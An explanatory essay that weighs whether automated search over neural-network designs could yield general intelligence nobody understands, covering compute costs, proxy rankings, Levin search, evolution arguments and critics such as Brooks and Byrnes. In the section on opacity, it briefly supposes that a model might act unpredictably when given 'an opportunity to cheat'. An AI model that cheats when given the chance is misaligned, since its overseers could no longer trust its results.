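# Could brute-force search over AI architectures produce general intelligence that nobody understands?

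## What is searched, and what a search costs

A neural network is a computer program in which many simple arithmetic operations feed into one another according to a fixed design. The design contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and training on data sets their values. Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks, and people arrived at their designs over several decades through theory, hunches, and trial and error. In principle, a computer could instead generate designs by the million, train and test each one, keep the best, and continue until one showed general intelligence, meaning ability that matches or exceeds people's across nearly all kinds of mental work. People usually cite biological evolution as a precedent, since it produced human brains without a designer. The winning design might work even though nobody, including the people who ran the search, could explain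 why.

Whether such a search is feasible depends on what it varies and on what each attempt costs.

### Weights, architecture and learning algorithm

A search could vary a neural network's weights, its architecture, or its learning algorithm. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the network. The architecture, which is fixed before training, is the set of operations the network performs and how they connect. The learning algorithm is the procedure that changes the weights in response to data, including how large a change it makes at each step and which measure of error it is designed to reduce.

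Ordinary training is already an automated search over a network's weights, which start at random values. The network makes a guess (in a language model, about the next word of a text), and the learning algorithm measures the error, uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce it, and moves them all slightly. After enough repetitions, the network is good at the task. People chose the architecture and the learning algorithm, but none of the final weights.

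Searching over architectures means wrapping a second search around this one. *Neural Architecture Search for Dense Prediction Tasks in Computer Vision* (2022) gives the usual formal statement:

find the architecture A that minimises L_val(A, w\*), where w\* is the set of weights that minimises L_train(A, w)

L_train is the error on the training data, and L_val is the error on validation data, which is not used to train the weights. The outer search can evaluate an architecture only after the inner search has found weights for it, so each outer step includes a full training run, and these runs account for most of the compute.

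The outer search also has less information to guide it. Calculus can show which direction to adjust a network's weights because they vary smoothly, but it can't do this for a discrete choice such as whether to use nine layers or ten. Some methods get around this by blending the alternatives into a continuous mixture, but otherwise a search over architectures must rely on the scores alone.

An architecture and its learning algorithm are hard to vary separately. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) note that swapping parts of a network can change its size considerably, which changes the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). They therefore let their search adjust the learning rate along with the parts. Otherwise, a good design can lose only because the training settings suited its rival.

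### The search loop

Most searches over architectures repeat a similar loop. The program generates a description of a candidate network, trains the network, and scores it on validation data. It keeps the candidates with the best scores and makes altered copies of them, perhaps by swapping one operation for another or adding a connection. Then it trains and scores the copies in the same way.

The fitness function is the score that determines which candidates survive. The people running the search can steer it toward what they want only through this function. If they want general intelligence but the function measures accuracy at labelling photographs, the search will produce accurate photograph labellers.

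The search space is the set of all designs the search can propose, and it can be enormous even when it looks modest. Jeong and colleagues build theirs from a network with up to 20 replaceable slots and up to eight options for each, which allows as many as 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations. An earlier version with finer slots had up to 10^90. Their program tests at most 160 candidates. Since nobody tests every design, "brute-force search" here means blind search on a very large scale, which proposes candidates by chance or enumeration and learns only from their scores.

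In a guided search, by contrast, the proposals draw on existing knowledge of the field. In *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026), for example, a language model writes candidate networks as code and is retrained on the better ones. Blind and guided search can overlap. A program that picks at random from a space laid out by experts uses a blind method, but the experts have already excluded most of the bad designs.

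### The price of a candidate

The bill for a search follows from the loop:

total cost = number of candidates × cost of scoring one candidate

Training makes up nearly all of the cost of scoring. Researchers measure it in FLOP, a count of single arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. (FLOP/s is a different quantity, the rate at which a machine performs them.) For language models a common approximation is:

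training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the network's weights, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Two are needed to multiply the weight by a value and add the product to a running sum, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. The rule fits networks that use every weight once per token, but it is inaccurate for designs that reuse weights or leave many of them idle. A search over architectures will include both, so the rule gives only a rough estimate of the computation needed.

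Training a small candidate with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^7) × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in training, so a single chip would finish in about five minutes.

A candidate the size of today's largest systems would take far more compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is some 4 billion times the compute needed for the small candidate. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, it could train about 200 million of the small candidates in a day. It would need three weeks to train one candidate the size of Grok 4, and 57 years to train a thousand.

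Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a single training run would use as much computing as those thousand candidates in a little over four years. But a full-size candidate would also have grown by then, so bigger budgets help the search less than one might expect.

Strong models can also take less compute than Grok 4 did. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that the very largest Claude models could still have used more under this statement. Even if 10^26 FLOP is enough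 for a frontier model, that is still almost nine orders of magnitude more than the small candidate takes, and a thousand full-size candidates would still fill that data centre for 11 years.

McCandlish's figure covers training the finished model but not finding the recipe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in the same coverage that most of the gain in ability now comes from better algorithms, while experiments still use huge amounts of computing. In terms of the cost rule, a final run that uses little computing can follow a search that used a great deal, even if people did much of the searching.

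### Small stand-ins

Fully training many full-size candidates takes too much computation, so searches look for faster ways to score them. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a standard survey of the field, describes full training as the simplest way to score a candidate, but notes that the computation it requires limits how many architectures a search can explore. Searches commonly use a smaller network, use a smaller dataset, or stop training early. Jeong and colleagues give each candidate 30% of its planned training and fully train only the best eight from each stage of their search. Khalid and colleagues go further, using networks of at most 500,000 parameters and a single pass through the training images. The total computation can vary enormously with how many candidates a search tries and how it scores them. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) cites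 two searches on the same set of small images, one of which took 27 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics chip) and the other 22,400.

A stand-in needs to rank the candidate designs in the same order as their full-size versions would rank, even if it can't predict how well each one will perform. The results of a search that uses stand-ins depend on this ranking holding at full size, and the evidence that it does is mixed.

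Some evidence suggests that smaller or shorter training runs can sometimes predict the results of larger ones. In *Small Data, Big Decisions* (2020), image-recognition architectures kept their ranking as the amount of training data changed, though the networks were large to begin with. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) reports that the ranking of three training strategies after one pass through the data held up with further training in five of six architectures and reversed in the sixth. The estimated size of the benefit was much less reliable, as an average gain of 1.9 points turned into a loss of 2.6. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a team that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from runs that used a thousandth of the computation.

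A factor of a thousand is only three orders of magnitude, however, and the gap between the 20-million-parameter candidate and Grok 4 is nearly ten. Rankings can reverse over much smaller gaps. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how many times to repeat a limited stock of training text. Repeating it 36 times worked better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but worse for one with 80 million, which is little more than twice the size. This result concerns data rather than architecture.

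The ranking of architectures can also change with more training. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares networks by how closely their internal activity matches that of the visual cortex. After very little training, CORnet-S, a network with a biologically inspired design, scores higher than vision transformers, which have a more generic design. With more training the gap narrows, and transformers can overtake CORnet-S. A search that scored its candidates early would have kept CORnet-S and discarded the transformers. This seems to be a general risk of scoring candidates on small tests. Built-in assumptions help most when a network has seen little data, so such tests will tend to favour designs that do well early over designs that would improve more with further training.

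Careful technique can make small training runs more reliable guides to larger ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 training runs and found that small models often ranked sets of training data wrongly for larger models, but that the rank correlation rose above 0.92 when the small models used very low learning rates. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.) Measuring that correlation, however, required training the larger models as well. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* argues more generally that only further runs at larger scale can establish whether the results of small experiments carry over.

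It is also hard to choose what a search for general intelligence should measure. Some abilities appear only in larger models, and a network with 20 million parameters can do almost none of the mental work in the definition above. On a direct test, every small candidate would score close to zero, so there would be no basis for choosing between them. The search needs a substitute measure on which small networks differ. The obvious one is how well they predict ordinary web text, but *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between models' rankings on that measure and their rankings on reasoning tasks. A combination of better-chosen measures reached 0.81, which is useful for picking a shortlist but would still misplace many candidates in a search of millions.

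### What it means that nobody understands it

If a search succeeded anyway, "nobody understands it" could mean that nobody knows why the design works, how the trained system computes its answers, or what it will do in new situations.

People can know exactly what a design is without knowing why it works. On one classification task, the search by Jeong and colleagues replaced two later stages of a network and inserted an extra normalisation step (which rescales the signals passing through) and another operation near the start. The error rate fell from 45.08% to 38.71%. Anyone can read the new design in full, but doing so doesn't show why the error rate fell. Jeong and colleagues say that such searches often produce networks with components a human designer would not add.

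A system is opaque when it works but nobody can explain how it produces its behaviour. A network can be opaque even if people designed its architecture by hand and had good reasons for every part, because training set the weights that determine how it computes its answers, and nobody wrote down what those weights do.

Predicting what a system will do is different from knowing how it works. People predict their friends fairly well without knowing anything about neurons, while a programmer who wrote every line of a chess program may have no idea what it will play next. AI developers can already use a model's error at predicting text to forecast how strong the model will be after the first stage of its training, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That forecast covers general strength, but not what the model will do with an unfamiliar request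 or an opportunity to cheat. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set limits on this measure and hold each limit until they can better understand and monitor how their systems behave.

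## The case that search can replace insight

The idea of finding an intelligent machine by trial and error, without first understanding how intelligence works, is about as old as the computer. Most of its defenders begin their argument with evolution.

### The example of evolution

In the essay that introduced his test of machine intelligence, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered how to write a program that could pass for a person in conversation. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty programmers would need fifty years, even if they discarded nothing. To save time, he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

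Nobody could expect to get the child program right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution. The child program's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and because someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it.

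That ability to diagnose failures makes Turing's proposal a guided search, though he expected the machine's teacher to be often "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can use only rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Blind search has the same limit because scores are its only feedback.

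Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, put more weight on computing power. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that the computers of the day were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but people struggled to achieve it until they had engines with enough power for their weight. The finer points of aerodynamics were easier to work out after some experience with bad aeroplanes. "With enough power anything will fly", he wrote, and he expected that people would likewise build clumsy intelligent machines before they had a good theory of intelligence.

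Moravec also argued that if evolution has made something, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult, because evolution and engineers face the same search problem. The number of possibilities to examine in finding the best arrangement of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts, but working in stages takes far fewer trials. If a design has 20 parts with ten options for each, testing every combination takes 10^20 trials. If a designer can settle five parts at a time and score each group separately, four rounds of 10^5 trials are enough, or 400,000 in all, though the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design. Evolution worked in stages too, building cells from proteins, organs from cells and animals from organs. However, the saving depends on each stage being useful by itself. If a group of parts does nothing measurable until all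 the others are in place, the search takes 10^20 trials again.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes Moravec's remark that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and only lacked fast enough machines, calling it "simply false". On Moravec's own figures, a computer of the time could fully process an image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Anyone who knew a brute-force solution to vision could therefore have demonstrated it already, though slowly. The note concedes, however, that the shortest path to AI may include the millionfold increase in computing power that Moravec wanted.

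Both sides were partly right. The fastest supercomputers had closed Moravec's million-fold gap by the late 1990s, but computer vision was still far worse than human vision, so computing power wasn't the only thing missing. Yet the neural networks that eventually did well at recognising images relied heavily on ideas from the 1980s, which had needed faster machines and more data to work well.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduced the argument from evolution to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce AI within centuries. Evolution had no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to do it much faster. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to reproduce artificially.

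Unlike Moravec, Chalmers thought the main bottleneck in AI was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If he was right, faster computers help only as far as people can use them to find algorithms, which is what a search over designs is supposed to do.

### Two arguments with different weaknesses

People could take evolution as a sign that the problem is solvable and then design a machine themselves. Alternatively, they could run something like evolution on a computer. Chalmers's second premise covers both, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, treat them as separate arguments. The two arguments share their opening premises:

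- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- Given that it did, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two cases. In the non-hard case, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and evolution follows it on most planets that have life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence.

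The argument from problem difficulty then adds:

- If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, building a machine to match it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before too long.

It follows that engineers will build human-level AI before long, by whatever method they like. The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces those two premises with a single one about computers:

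- Before long, computers will be fast enough to apply as much selection to a population of programs, within a human timescale, as natural selection applied to our ancestors.

Here the conclusion is that artificial evolution will itself produce systems with human-level intelligence.

The argument from problem difficulty is weakest where it moves from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and it isn't obvious that a few thousand researchers can manage a problem it solved with those resources. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this step relies on optimism about human ingenuity, and that the evidence for such optimism has to come from something other than evolution. If that evidence were strong enough, the example of evolution would be unnecessary, because ingenious engineers could then solve even problems that would defeat a blind process.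 The argument also does little to show that search can replace insight, since the engineers supply the insight.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires a great deal of computing but no brilliant engineers. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a straightforward rerun of evolution would still be infeasible after another century of hardware improvement. A less faithful rerun could take much less computing. Natural selection didn't specifically favor intelligence, and much of evolution went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal also kept recurring. A programmer could avoid this waste and give the candidates a graded series of intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom were confident that this would save a lot of computing, but found no good basis for estimating how much.

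Both arguments also assume that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Human existence doesn't establish this, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If the assumption is false, artificial evolution would also need more computation, since the search might have to repeat the history of a vast number of planets to succeed once.

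### Levin's universal search

Blind search provably succeeds on some problems. In 1973 the Soviet computer scientist Leonid Levin published a procedure that tries every possible program and works on any problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed answer.

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains the idea using two programs. Someone who doesn't know which of them will solve a problem faster can run both side by side, each at half speed, and stop as soon as one gives the right answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's search does the same with all programs. There are infinitely many of them, so they can't all have equal shares of the computer's time. Instead, each program p gets this share:

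share of p = 2^−length(p)

Length is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves a program's share of the time. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and an 11-bit program gets 1/2,048. With a suitable encoding, all the programs' shares add up to no more than one.

A real computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, but it can take turns. In the version that Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out, the search starts with a small time budget. It runs each sufficiently short program for that program's share of the budget, checks any answers, and if none is correct, doubles the budget and starts again. If some program p solves the problem, the search will finish within this limit:

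search time < 2^(length(p) + 1) × runtime(p)

The runtime includes checking the answer. The extra 1 in the exponent allows for the earlier rounds, which together take less time than the last one.

Suppose a 20-bit program can solve a puzzle in 1,000 steps. It gets about one millionth of the search time, so the budget must reach about a billion steps before the program can finish. Including the earlier rounds, the search takes at most 2.1 billion steps, or a few seconds on a laptop.

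If the program has 100 bits, about as many as a dozen typed characters, and still needs only 1,000 steps, the limit rises to 2.5 × 10^33 steps. Even if the 700,000-chip data centre described earlier could perform one step for every arithmetic operation, it would need nearly 300,000 years. A program of 125 kilobytes, which is small by today's standards, has a million bits, which makes the multiplier about 301,000 digits long.

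The guarantee is equally valid in all three cases. If a generally intelligent program exists and a computer can reliably recognise one, Levin's search will eventually find it. Theorists call the search optimal because the multiplier depends only on the length of the program, not on the size of the puzzle. But as Hutter notes, the multiplier is so large that nobody can use the search in this form. General intelligence also lacks the quick check that the method needs, since testing for it could mean putting each candidate through something like a childhood.

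Evolution needed far fewer trials than Levin's search would because it could build on partial success. Levin's search discards a program that is almost right along with one that prints nonsense, whereas evolution keeps the better of two failures and modifies it. This helps only if better failures tend to lead toward success, which is why it matters so much whether a series of small improvements can lead to intelligence.

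Shortening the program that the search has to find also makes the search faster. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of this branch of theory, proposed in 1985 that a machine should store its solutions to old problems. A new program could then consist mostly of short references to those solutions, as Chedid explains. If this cut the 100-bit program to 20 bits, the search would be about 10^24 times faster.

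Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give a general formula for the largest speed-up that past data can provide:

log(speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the data, and I(h : D) is the number of bits the data contain about the solution. With logarithms to base 2, each relevant bit can halve the search time. Achille and Soatto add that a system with unlimited time and memory wouldn't need to learn anything, since it could use brute force to solve any problem whose solutions can be checked. They compare such a system to a savant and don't regard what it does as intelligence.

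The formula applies wherever the information comes from. In Solomonoff's scheme, the machine collects it by solving easier problems first. In Schaul and Schmidhuber's *Towards Practical Universal Search*, people supplied the information by giving the shortest codes to powerful instructions suited to the problem, which made the search fast enough to be useful. Only Solomonoff's approach would let search replace human insight, and it needs a series of problems in which each solution makes the next easier to find.

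### The bitter lesson

Others base the case on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns from rewards), argues that the biggest lesson of seventy years of research is that general methods able to use more and more computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. During one research project, the available computing hardly changes, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, computing gets so much cheaper that simpler, more general methods outperform programs built that way. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to give computers a human understanding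 of the game.

Sutton also argues in the essay that the contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space and objects, are endlessly complex. He thinks researchers should therefore stop trying to build them into AI systems, and should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover this complexity.

In the essay's historical examples, computing replaced knowledge about chess or images, but the general methods still came from researchers. People wrote the chess programs that searched over moves, and they designed both the architecture and the learning algorithm used in vision. Computing might take over that work as well, but the examples don't show this happening.

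Sutton himself relies on researchers rather than blind search to work out how a learning agent should operate. The Alberta Plan, a research programme he published with two colleagues in 2022, lists steps for doing this. He has also used the bitter lesson to criticise language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn by imitating what people have written, and predicted that systems learning from their own experience would overtake them.

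### Automating the researchers

The computer scientist Jeff Clune wants to automate the invention of AI methods. In a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, he describes the usual approach to AI as manual, with researchers discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hoping to assemble them later. He suspects that assembling them would be extremely hard, because there may be a great many and they would interact in complicated ways. He proposes instead an algorithm that starts out simple and produces general intelligence by itself.

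Clune's proposal has three pillars: automated search for architectures, automated search for learning algorithms, and automatic creation of learning environments, the worlds and tasks in which candidates learn and are tested. People can't write enough tasks by hand to cover every ability that a general intelligence needs, so a program would have to keep inventing new ones, neither too easy nor too hard for the current learners, which is a form of open-ended search. Clune considered the third pillar the least explored. It would also provide the long series of problems that Solomonoff's scheme requires, in which solving one helps with the next.

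Clune's main evidence is a trend that Sutton also noticed. Computer vision researchers used to design by hand the features a program should look for, until networks that learned their own features did better. Clune expected learned architectures and learning algorithms to replace hand-designed ones too. He accepted that the approach might take a huge amount of computing, but hoped that shortcuts would let it use much less than evolution on Earth did. People would still have to design the outer algorithm, including the space of environments it can create and the rule for which ones to keep.

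Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, returns to the comparison with flight to make a more modest claim. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) imagines a debate from before the first aeroplanes. One side predicts that people will fly at around the time their engines produce as much power for their weight as bird muscle. The other objects that birds took evolution billions of generations, and that engineers may have to evolve flying machines in a similar way, adjusting the blueprints after each round of crashes. The historical data on engines support the first side. Kokotajlo thinks that computing on the scale of the human brain could be a similar milestone for AI.

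He grants that computing may not be enough. There may be missing ingredients, perhaps many, which he calls "special sauce", but he claims that computing can automate the search for them. AI designs run on computers, as do tests of many of the abilities people want from them, so more computing allows more trials. Someone with a thousand times the computing needed to train one brain-sized network for the equivalent of a childhood could try a thousand such networks. In this respect, search is easier for AI than it was for flight, where every trial required a physical machine and often wrecked it.

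A thousand trials might well settle the remaining details if large networks already have most of what they need for general intelligence. But if they lack something fundamental that nobody has thought of, blind trials are unlikely to find it. Testing smaller networks would allow more trials, though the results might not hold at full size.

### What would have to be true

The search must be feasible with the computing power available. Levin's theorem shows that a guarantee of eventual success is of very little use without a limit on the computation required. For artificial evolution, that requirement depends on how much computation natural selection used and how much of it a programmer could avoid repeating.

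The argument also requires that evolution didn't produce intelligence by luck. A search can reach intelligence by keeping small improvements if a smooth path leads there. But if human brains depended on some extremely unlikely steps, a search could run many times more trials than evolution did and still not find intelligence.

Finally, for search to replace insight, it would have to discover ingredients that its designers couldn't have described in advance. If experts have narrowed the search space or graded the tests, they deserve part of the credit for any success.

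## The case that blind search is not enough

Critics of the argument from evolution accept that nobody designed the human brain. Some deny that evolution succeeded through the sheer number of its trials, and others expect engineers to build an intelligent machine long before anyone could evolve one.

### Too few creatures to try every genome

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum estimated, very roughly, that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. As Shulman and Bostrom recount, he was arguing that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

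Trying every possible sequence becomes hopeless even for very short genomes. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^n possible sequences of n letters. If 10^40 creatures had each tried a different sequence, they could have covered every sequence of 66 letters but not every sequence of 67. A gene of 1,000 letters has about 10^602 possible sequences. A genome of a million letters, which is small even for a bacterium, has about 10^602,060.

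Evolution didn't need to try every sequence, however, because many different ones may work. Igel and Toussaint (2003), in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials for a search that has no clue where the good candidates are and never repeats one:

average trials = (number of candidates + 1) / (number of good candidates + 1)

If one in 10^40 sequences of 1,000 letters made a working gene, then by this formula 10^40 creatures would be about enough to find one. Baum's count therefore rules out brute force only if working designs are rarer than one in 10^40. For brains they probably are, since many genes have to work together. If a brain needed 100 new genes at once, and one sequence in 10^10 worked for each gene, only one combination in 10^1000 would work.

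A search needs far fewer trials when it can build on small improvements. Suppose each correct letter in the 1,000-letter gene made a creature slightly fitter, whatever the other letters were. A search could then settle one position at a time, and testing the three alternatives at each position would take at most 3,000 trials. This search still learns only from scores, but it is fast because the problem's structure lets it improve each letter separately. In real genes, the effect of one letter often depends on others, but Baum concluded that evolution must have exploited some kind of structure. Tufts University's course page *COMP 150 ECP* gives his main thesis that meaning comes from capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world, and that thought is all about meaning.

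Someone who favours search can accept all of this, because artificial evolution also keeps its better candidates and builds on them. Baum's count is an argument against enumeration and pure guessing, but not against a search that works like evolution. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that Baum considers only one planet. With enough planets, evolution might succeed on one of them by luck even without much structure to exploit, which would weaken his inference.

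Baum also argues, and this is harder to answer, that evolution made some of its important progress before the first nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago. Most estimates of what a search would have to repeat start with those nervous systems, so they leave the earlier progress out. That progress was in how genomes are organised, which Baum considers a valuable representation for an evolutionary search because small changes to the code often produce useful changes in the creature. A programmer would have to invent a comparably good way of writing down designs, or use computing power to evolve one.

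### The no-free-lunch theorems

A more abstract objection is that no search method is better than guessing unless it suits the problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a precise version of this. They consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem f gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm chooses each new candidate using only the candidates it has already tried and their scores, and revisits don't count as trials. For any two algorithms a and b, and any number of trials m:

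Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b), summing over every possible problem f

Here P is the probability that the algorithm gets the sequence of scores d. Because the totals match for every sequence, the two algorithms perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the scores. Over all possible problems, an algorithm that moves toward better scores does no better than one that moves toward worse scores or picks at random.

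The theorem gives every possible problem equal weight. As Igel and Toussaint explain, later work showed that the same result holds for a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling any problem's scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set.

Suppose there are four designs and exactly one works. If it could be any of the four, the set of possible cases is closed under permutation, and every search needs 2.5 trials on average to find the right one. If the fourth design never works, the set is no longer closed. A search that tries the other three first now needs two trials on average, while a search that starts with the fourth needs three. Both searches use only scores, but the first suits the problem better.

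Very few sets of problems meet the condition of being closed under permutation. With four designs and scores of 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets do. Igel and Toussaint also prove that the condition fails whenever neighbouring designs never differ in score by the largest possible amount. That is a mild assumption about neural networks, since a small change to a design rarely turns the best network into the worst.

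Giving equal weight to every possible problem also puts nearly all the weight on noise. Of all bit strings of any given length, at most one in 1,024 can be shortened by 11 bits or more, whereas real data usually compress well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that real problems share this simplicity and that neural networks favour it. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks into images, then trained computer vision networks on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new examples, even though the tables had no spatial structure.

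The theorems therefore don't show whether a search for intelligence would succeed or fail. Outside their conditions, some algorithms can do better than others, but this doesn't show which ones or by how much. Igel and Toussaint call it a "Free Appetizer". The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues concerns patterns in data, but a search over architectures also needs similar architectures to get similar scores and improvements to lead to further improvements. Whether that is true all the way to general intelligence is an empirical question.

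Goldblum and colleagues also offer some support for very large searches. One might worry that the winner among so many candidates would owe its score to luck. If M is the number of possible designs, and the search gives them all equal weight beforehand, a standard bound that they use becomes:

true error ≤ measured error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This bound holds with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of validation examples. For a space of 10^18 designs and 50,000 examples, the true error is at most 2.1 percentage points above the measured error, with 99% probability. A search can therefore choose from a huge number of designs and still measure the error of its choice fairly accurately. However, the bound covers only new examples of the same kind as those in the test, and somebody had to choose the test.

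### Human insight in the set-up

People also decide which designs a search can propose and what environment the candidates learn in. If those decisions require a deep understanding of intelligence, the search has not removed the need for insight.

In *A Better Lesson* (2019), published six days after Sutton's bitter lesson, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar complaint about it. Sutton had used computer vision as an example of general methods beating human knowledge. But the networks that did so well at labelling images were convolutional, and people had designed their early layers to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

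He also discussed a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People avoid this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Judging an object's real colour from an image is complicated, and the network had not learned to do it from tens of millions of pictures. Better training data might help, but then people would be putting their knowledge into the pictures and labels. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because it only moves the human work somewhere else. He wanted researchers to count everything a solution requires, including the ingenuity that goes into architectures, data sets and training methods.

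The same accounting applies to architecture search. Jeong and colleagues shrank their search space by up to 72 orders of magnitude by choosing coarser slots before their program tested anything. The environment matters too. Shulman and Bostrom note that evolution already had a physically realistic world, while simulating one in complete detail would take an infeasible amount of computing. They think a purpose-built environment would work better anyway, because it could reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes. That seems plausible, but someone would have to know which tasks lead to abstract reasoning.

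Some of Brooks's case has not held up. He wrote that most machine learning problems needed a person to design a specific network. Goldblum and colleagues describe the opposite trend, in which hand-built methods for particular tasks gave way to convolutional and recurrent networks, and then to the transformer, a single architecture that now handles text, images and much else. Brooks also considered the growth in training costs unsustainable, but it has continued. His central point still holds, because people designed the transformer, though they needed to know less about each particular task.

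The best reply to Brooks is that setting a problem can be far easier than solving it. Anyone can write down the rules of chess without being able to play well, and a program can learn to play from the rules alone. If general intelligence is like this, a search set up with modest insight could produce a great deal that nobody put in. But one reader commented under Brooks's post that the trick is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do so. In chess, the rules determine what can safely be excluded, but nobody has comparable rules for general intelligence.

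### Engineers may get there first

Even if a blind search could work, people might build the same thing sooner by ordinary engineering. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes this case in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He defines the evolution analogy by three ingredients:

- **Outer and inner algorithms.** People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner one, as evolution found the algorithm that brains run.
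- **The outer algorithm as lead designer.** The search does most of the real design work, and people can't tell how the result operates.
- **The inner algorithm as the AGI.** The result can think and learn without further help from the search, just as people can answer a hard question without waiting for their descendants to evolve.

Byrnes expects AGI to lack at least one of these ingredients. If the outer algorithm doesn't lead the design, automated search only adjusts settings in something people wrote, and he puts neural architecture search in this category. If the last ingredient is missing, the outer algorithm keeps running as part of the finished system, as he thinks learning does throughout a human life. He prefers to compare the human genome to an AI system's source code and a person's lifetime of learning to its training, with engineers taking the place of evolution.

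His main reason is that learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search. Search works best for algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run, because each test includes a long period of learning, and in his view it rests on a few simple principles that people can work out. He knew of no important learning algorithm that an automated search had discovered from scratch.

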